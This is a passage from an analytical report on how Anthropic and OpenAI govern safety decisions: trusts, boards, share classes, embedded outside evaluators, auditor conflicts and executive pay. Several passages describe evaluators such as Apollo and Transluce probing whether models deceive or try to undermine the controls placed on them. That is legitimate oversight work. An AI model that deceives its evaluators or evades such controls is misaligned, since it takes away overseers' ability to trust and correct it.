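A joint pause might not cost developers much money. If all the leading developers stopped training for a while, each could use some of the idle machines to sell existing models without fear that a rival would release a better one. Customers would have some reason to complain, because companies that agree to delay better products resemble a cartel. Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing, and making it lawful may require the government's help.

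Anthropic could answer its critics better with a specific conditional offer that names the training it would stop, for how long, and which rivals would have to stop at the same time. The delays required by version 3.0 come closer to such an offer, but Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough to trigger them. Anthropic would lose almost nothing by making a precise offer if the rivals refused, and if they accepted, outsiders could see whether Anthropic kept its word.

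## Boards and trusts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that is supposed to stop investors from deciding how safe a model must be. Anthropic's is a trust that elects most of the board, and OpenAI's is a charitable foundation that appoints the whole board. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to put safety before profit.

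### What the directors must balance

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on safety if they believe it will serve shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit written into the company's charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

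This duty is easy to satisfy under Delaware law. A board's decision meets it if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved the decision. If two boards read the same worrying test report, and one delays the model while the other releases it with extra monitoring, both have probably obeyed the law. The legal form therefore protects directors who choose caution but doesn't require them to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise describes the law as permitting directors to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

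Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue the company for negligence, but cannot sue its directors for giving the public too little weight. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares in a private company, or the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth in a listed one. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, the minimum fell from about $22 billion worth of shares to $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares. An investor who wanted faster releases or a wealthy safety campaigner could now bring a case, but either would probably lose because the test is so lenient.

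Under Delaware law, owning shares also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing these interests, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A director with billions of dollars in stock can therefore count as disinterested under that law, despite having a conflict under the Institute of Medicine's definition.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's prospectus separates the right to profit from the right to vote.

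| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

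The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The founders effectively choose the other three, because their single Class F share outvotes everyone else combined. The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

The trust has no say in daily business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Those directors hold four of the seven votes, which may not always be enough. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some board decisions need a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds, the trust's directors would need a fifth vote.

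Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independence. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan knows an industry whose products must pass long trials before going on sale. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Anthropic's example suggests that such a law would also need to specify who may serve on the committee.

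Once most of the founders have left Anthropic and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the trust to run it after enough of them leave.

### How the founders can remove the trust

Anthropic set up its trust so that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, describes this as a failsafe. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees whenever they liked, and that Anthropic had not published the terms that would settle the question. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later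 made some of those terms public, using the company's charter obtained from the state of Delaware.

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, considered the shareholders' power a strength of the arrangement. He told Gioino in June that trustees who know investors can remove them will "back off" before a dispute reaches that point.

The rule for dissolving the trust seems to have changed by the time of the listing. Dissolution now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one co-founder can therefore block it. Outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, so Fried's argument is now much weaker.

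But Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralize its rights. Mowshowitz also says these two groups can together overrule the trust, which suggests that employees' votes would count in the decision.

The need for unanimity among the founders gives the trust some protection. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of agreeing to dissolve it and decided independently, all of them would agree only 48% of the time. But they would probably not decide independently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a close-knit group who left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they would more likely all agree or all refuse. Trustees who knew this might also yield to the founders without a vote.

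### What the trust has done

Anthropic plans to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and the trustees choose their own successors. Past appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

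The trust's known decisions are mostly appointments. It appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, to the board in May 2025. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in the social effects of AI, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The trust also advises the company, and its 2023 terms entitled it to advance notice of certain major board actions.

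There is no public record of the trust removing a director or stopping a release against management's wishes. It may settle disagreements in private, or it may never have had a serious one. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay the release of Mythos. He added that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the trust could do if the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees didn't.

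### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit that had controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation and stayed in charge. Because a charity was giving up part of its stake in the business, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and it agreed to several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
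- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.
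- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore profit when deciding a safety question, while Anthropic's have to weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's committee can also stop a model directly, which Anthropic's trust cannot do.

The directors, however, are less independent. Gioino reports that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. Fried argues that Sam Altman selected the current board, and that the new directors are no more constrained than the old ones were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, including under people who haven't been chosen yet.

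Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI. It received about 26% of the company in the conversion, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and it funds its charitable work from that stake. If a delay lowers OpenAI's value, the Foundation has less to give away. Its directors don't keep the money, but loyalty to a charity's budget can still be a secondary interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition.

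Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them. OpenAI's new structure was still in place after the verdict, but Fried expects more pressure on it from the stock market. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the terms. He is less worried that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation's safety duties remain.

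Other leading developers don't have an outside body of this kind. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and xAI is part of Musk's SpaceX.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit had formal control of the company and no duty to make money for investors. On November 17 they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

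Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered them jobs. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff all pressed for Altman's return. Many employees held valuable equity, and his dismissal put at risk an upcoming sale of some of it to investors at a valuation of more than $80 billion.

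The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone stay, and an AI company is worth very little without its staff. Employees can therefore have power over a board without a vote or the legal authority to overrule it.

The crisis over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI does not clearly show what happens when a board acts on safety grounds, because accounts of the cause differ. Gioino reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, while a law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not worries about product safety. The directors also explained very little in public, so employees had no evidence of danger to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Employees might be more willing to support a board that could point to a failed safety test.

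Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still in charge, the directors who most wanted caution are gone, and prominent safety researchers have left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, but the failed dismissal probably discouraged later directors from trying anything similar.

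During the crisis, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, which seems too confident. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, but the directors it elects presumably could, and Anthropic's employees could then react as OpenAI's did.

NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, about $44 million each on average, though individual holdings must vary enormously. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Owning this stock may make staff more protective of the share price, but selling a few million dollars' worth could also allow those who worry about safety to afford to resign in protest.

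### A three-month delay worth $5 billion

Suppose a company's safety staff ask for three more months to test a model that would earn $5 billion in that time. The $5 billion is about 29% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or 25 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The table shows who would have a say in that decision at each company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first decision | The chief executive and the official in charge of the safety framework | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
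| Who hears about it | The board and the trust | The Foundation's safety committee, which can ask for reports |
| Who can stop the release | The board | The safety committee or the board |
| Who can replace the directors | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | The Foundation for all seats |
| Who could weaken the check | All seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders | The Foundation's board, after notifying the attorneys general of any significant change |
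| Who holds shares | Founders, employees, Amazon, Google and the public | The Foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors |

The first two rows are based on the safety frameworks that both companies published in 2025. Anthropic's framework required executives to tell the board and the trust about a decision to proceed before acting on it. Later versions may differ in detail.

If the chief executive agrees to wait, the delay will almost certainly happen. Investors at either company could complain or sell their shares, but they could not order a release, and a lawsuit would probably fail. But if Anthropic's share price fell by 5% because investors thought the company was losing its lead, its market value would drop by about $55 billion, eleven times the postponed revenue.

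Most of the people deciding would bear part of that loss. Each founder owns between 241 and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and would lose about $1 billion on paper. An employee with an average holding would lose about $2.2 million. The trustees would lose nothing. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest, but the remaining 20% is still worth about $4 billion per founder. They also can't sell quickly ahead of bad news, because the listing rules lock up their shares for up to a year.

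The two companies differ more if the chief executive refuses to delay the release. OpenAI's safety committee could halt it that day, but only if its members were willing to defy colleagues on the Foundation's board, who could presumably replace them afterwards. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in that.

At Anthropic, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to vote for a delay, or replace them with people who would. Either would take time, and the trustees might learn of the dispute only a few days before the release. Once the model was on sale, removing a director would do little to limit the damage. If the board did delay the release, the founders would have to accept the delay or try to dissolve the trust. A three-month delay hardly seems worth such a public fight, so they would probably accept it, but they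 might not accept a delay of two years.

The hardest case for either company would be if the chief executive wanted to release a model and most of the staff agreed. OpenAI's committee has the stronger legal position, and Anthropic's trustees have less to lose, but neither group could run its company if the staff left. The outcome would depend mostly on how frightening the model's test results were and whether employees believed them.

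### Are these bodies worth having?

The best argument for these boards and trusts is that somebody with no money at stake should be able to object. Nearly everyone else with authority at Anthropic gets richer when the share price rises. A safety researcher whose manager ignores a warning can also, in principle, take it to a trustee or committee member who doesn't depend on the product's success.

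These governance structures also give a cautious chief executive some protection from shareholders. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that it may delay or abandon opportunities. Shareholders who bought after reading that will find it hard to claim that a delay betrayed them. At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic's structure protects a chief executive who means this better than an ordinary company's would, but it does much less to restrain one who doesn't.

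In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) make a broader case against the model. They object that both companies raise billions from investors who want profits, then let "self-appointed" people decide how much of the profit to give up. They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever shares by state pension funds followed, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over several months. In 2022, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

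The comparison has limits because Unilever's shares may have fallen partly for other reasons, and Fried and Reiter studied only three companies, one of which had not yet faced a crisis. The stakes also differ, since the Ben & Jerry's directors imposed a large cost on investors over a licence in one market, whereas a trustee who stops a dangerous model may be protecting both investors and people who own no shares. Still, the episode shows that a determined owner can undo a guardian's decision, and other founders have noticed. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to start AI companies, and neither gave theirs a guardian of this kind.

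A more practical weakness is that trustees and outside directors learn most of what they know from management. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The 2025 conditions should make that less likely, because they let the safety committee's chair attend the company's board meetings. But a part-time trustee with no engineering staff can't rerun a hacking test or search a model's training records. If managers say two weeks of testing is enough and the safety staff want three months, the trustee needs advice from someone outside the dispute who has examined the model.

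## Outside evaluators, auditors and executive pay

In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI agreed to do the same in November. These evaluators can study models and internal records in ways a part-time trustee cannot, but the developers choose them and decide what they may see.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic gives the most access to METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture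 could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the removed text. These terms are better than evaluators had reason to expect. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

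Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and try to make them misbehave. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

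Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run its joint group with Anthropic have an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy. US law bars a listed company's financial auditor from selling it most kinds of consulting, but no such rule covers the firm that tests the company's models.

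Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR also has only six evaluators at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, or roughly 880 for each evaluator. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time just keeping up.

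### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, including METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Apollo's access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms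 the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before customers see it.

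The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if this one refused.

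Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In each case below, the developer chose the evaluator, and under the published terms no evaluator can stop a release.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
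| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies access and tokens | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk assessors see | Its findings, apart from redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers the computing | Selected models, tests and records | Findings on released models, apart from redactions |

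Transluce comes closest to being able to stop a release, because it will send its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases.

### What METR has reported so far

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, shortly before the company listed its shares. Both came from a project that began before the embedded team arrived. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI.

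METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

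This is some evidence of independence, since Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed it just before its listing. Outsiders can't check much of it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

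Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons may be true, but since both favor redaction, outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

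### The White House Accord and the state laws

In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a board committee and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty under it for choosing a friendly auditor or ignoring a critical one. OpenAI presents its November pilots partly as a way of keeping its promise.

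In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets standards for organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and how to define an adequate audit.

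Standards and a registry could keep unqualified firms out, but evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in.

Mandatory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. That seems to be a reason to write better rules, since a voluntary audit lets a company do even less.

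### Who sets the criteria?

Conrad Stosz used to head the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, he objects that AI companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves instead of asking for stronger government oversight. Stosz now works for Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, so he has an interest in who writes the rules. But his criticism also applies to Transluce's own deal with OpenAI.

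Stosz is right about the choice of evaluator, which is a matter of record. The developers have a partial answer on government oversight. OpenAI says it supports independent audits if the government doesn't regulate. Anthropic has endorsed pooling the money that pays evaluators, and acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Dario Amodei also points to Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's 2025 safety law.

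Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Nathan Calvin objects that it would override significant parts of state law and seems to make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. Mowshowitz, who reproduces Calvin's criticism, thinks the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. If Calvin is right, the company is asking for regulation that would leave it with most of the important decisions.

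### Why a checker has its own conflict

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A seller who disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so an agency that was too strict lost business. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat this mistake.

A simple inequality describes the temptation. Let *g* be the value of future work with a developer, and *p* the increase in the chance of losing that work if the evaluator writes a harsh report. Let *b* be the chance that somebody exposes a softened report, and *L* what the exposure would cost the evaluator. Looking only at its own interests, the evaluator gains by softening the report when

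*pg* > *bL*

Suppose future work from a developer is worth $2 million to an evaluator, a harsh report makes losing that work 30 percentage points more likely, and being caught softening the report would cost the evaluator $5 million. Softening the report then saves an expected $600,000, so it is profitable if the chance of being caught is below 12%. Redactions lower that chance because other researchers cannot see the evidence.

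Refusing payment lowers *g* but doesn't reduce it to zero. METR takes donations instead of fees, but it uses the developers' tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and it would have much less to study without their models. Its staff presumably also want to stay in a position to spot dangers early. An interest in keeping access is harder to remove than a fee, because the evaluator needs that access to do its job.

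The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard doesn't prevent evaluators' donors from having undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister co-founded the developer and offers him a job in the middle of the evaluation, at four times the evaluator's salary.

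Bak-Coleman's evidence does not fully support his description of such evaluations as "clearly captured". METR's November findings are not what one would expect from a captured evaluator. The gap over job offers still deserves attention, because developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

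### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best-known test of how to fix this kind of conflict took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Plants that could pollute badly had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to try something different. They divided 473 plants at random, leaving 240 under the old system and moving 233 to a new one with these changes:

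- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. The ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly.

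Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it did not come only from using better auditors.

By the end of the experiment, the plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. Because the changes were introduced together, their separate effects cannot be measured precisely. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

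### Would it work for AI?

The Gujarat changes affected both sides of the inequality. Random assignment and pooled payment reduced *p*, because a plant could no longer punish a strict auditor by hiring somebody else, and back-checks raised *b*. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluators, but some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Pooled payment is the easiest option. Fifty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A levy on developers could cover that with little effect on their finances. The pool would not help an evaluator that still depends on the developer's goodwill for access, so a law would also have to guarantee access.

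Random assignment is harder because so few groups have the skills. Anthropic and OpenAI both use METR, and OpenAI's four assessors are not interchangeable, since an expert in the inner workings of models may know little about biological weapons. A lottery would have to draw from a short list for each subject. Every evaluator on the list would also have to be trusted with secrets, some belonging to rival companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and METR's embedded team at Anthropic works separately from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. A new evaluator would need similar arrangements before entering the lottery.

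AI lacks an equivalent of the pollution meter, which makes back-checks harder to use, although they seem the most promising option to methodical regulators. A second visit to a plant can roughly confirm its true emissions, but two honest teams testing a model for deception can disagree because they wrote different scenarios. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to generalize results beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore be difficult. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests and read the unredacted evidence in private, which would catch the cruder kinds of softening.

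The last difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could punish or even close a plant, and honest audits had an effect because plants faced possible punishment. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can tell the public and the board, but then has to hope that someone acts. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect independent evaluators to report more honestly, but much less reason to expect safer models unless somebody has the power to respond.

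### Risk officers and staff who speak up

Outside evaluators are temporary, so a developer also needs employees who can object to a release. Banks usually have a chief risk officer and an internal audit department that can go directly to the board, which makes it harder for executives to hide a bad finding or dismiss the person who made it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules, said in 2009 that risk-control staff's pay should not depend on the business they oversee.

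A similar officer at an AI developer would need the right to see test results before management edits them, and protection from dismissal by anyone but the board. The Accord's internal controls and board committee could provide both if companies chose to set them up that way.

Anthropic has put much of its safety work under McCandlish, a co-founder. This is an advantage because colleagues will find it hard to ignore a founder. But unlike a typical bank risk officer, he also helped build the company and owns a large part of it.

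Ordinary employees need legal protection when they report safety problems. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. This protection matters more when evaluators cannot freely interview staff. An OpenAI employee not chosen by the company for an interview with Apollo may have no other safe way to report a problem. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help.

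In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes him as alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and citing 80 incidents. No court has tested these claims yet. The case could reveal the internal records that outsiders would need to judge whether revenue influenced particular decisions.

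### Bonuses and shares

No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI ties executives' bonuses to safety, or bars the people who decide on safety from having revenue targets. Microsoft set a partial precedent in 2024 when, after serious security failures, it said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity.

A safety bonus is harder to design than a sales bonus. Paying for fewer incidents rewards managers who don't report them, and paying for delays rewards even pointless ones. A better bonus would reward executives for finding problems early and fixing them, with an outside evaluator confirming the work. The company could withhold the money for several years and cancel it if a hidden problem came to light. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues recommend that auditors examine incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, so audits could cover pay.

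Even a well-designed safety bonus would be small next to the shares that employees and founders own. An average Anthropic employee holds about $44 million in equity, so a 2.3% fall in the share price would cancel out a $1 million bonus. For a co-founder with about $20 billion in shares, a 0.005% fall would be enough. The founders have pledged four fifths of their shares to charity, but even counting only the remaining fifth, a 0.025% fall would cancel out the bonus.

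Freeing a safety officer from revenue targets would not be enough to remove the conflict of interest, because an officer who owns shares in the developer still benefits from higher sales.

Shares can encourage caution too, particularly if the owner can't sell them for years. A catastrophe would probably make them worthless, so a long-term shareholder has a reason to prevent one. But a shareholder can lose only the value of the shares, while the harm to everyone else could be far greater. Unvested shares also discourage employees from resigning, and few people would give up that much money to make a point. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who called for a pause in AI development, left Anthropic in September before his equity had vested, according to NDTV.

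A developer could pay the few people who approve releases in cash, with no shares and no bonus linked to sales. It would need to pay them very well, because their colleagues might be earning tens of millions of dollars in stock.
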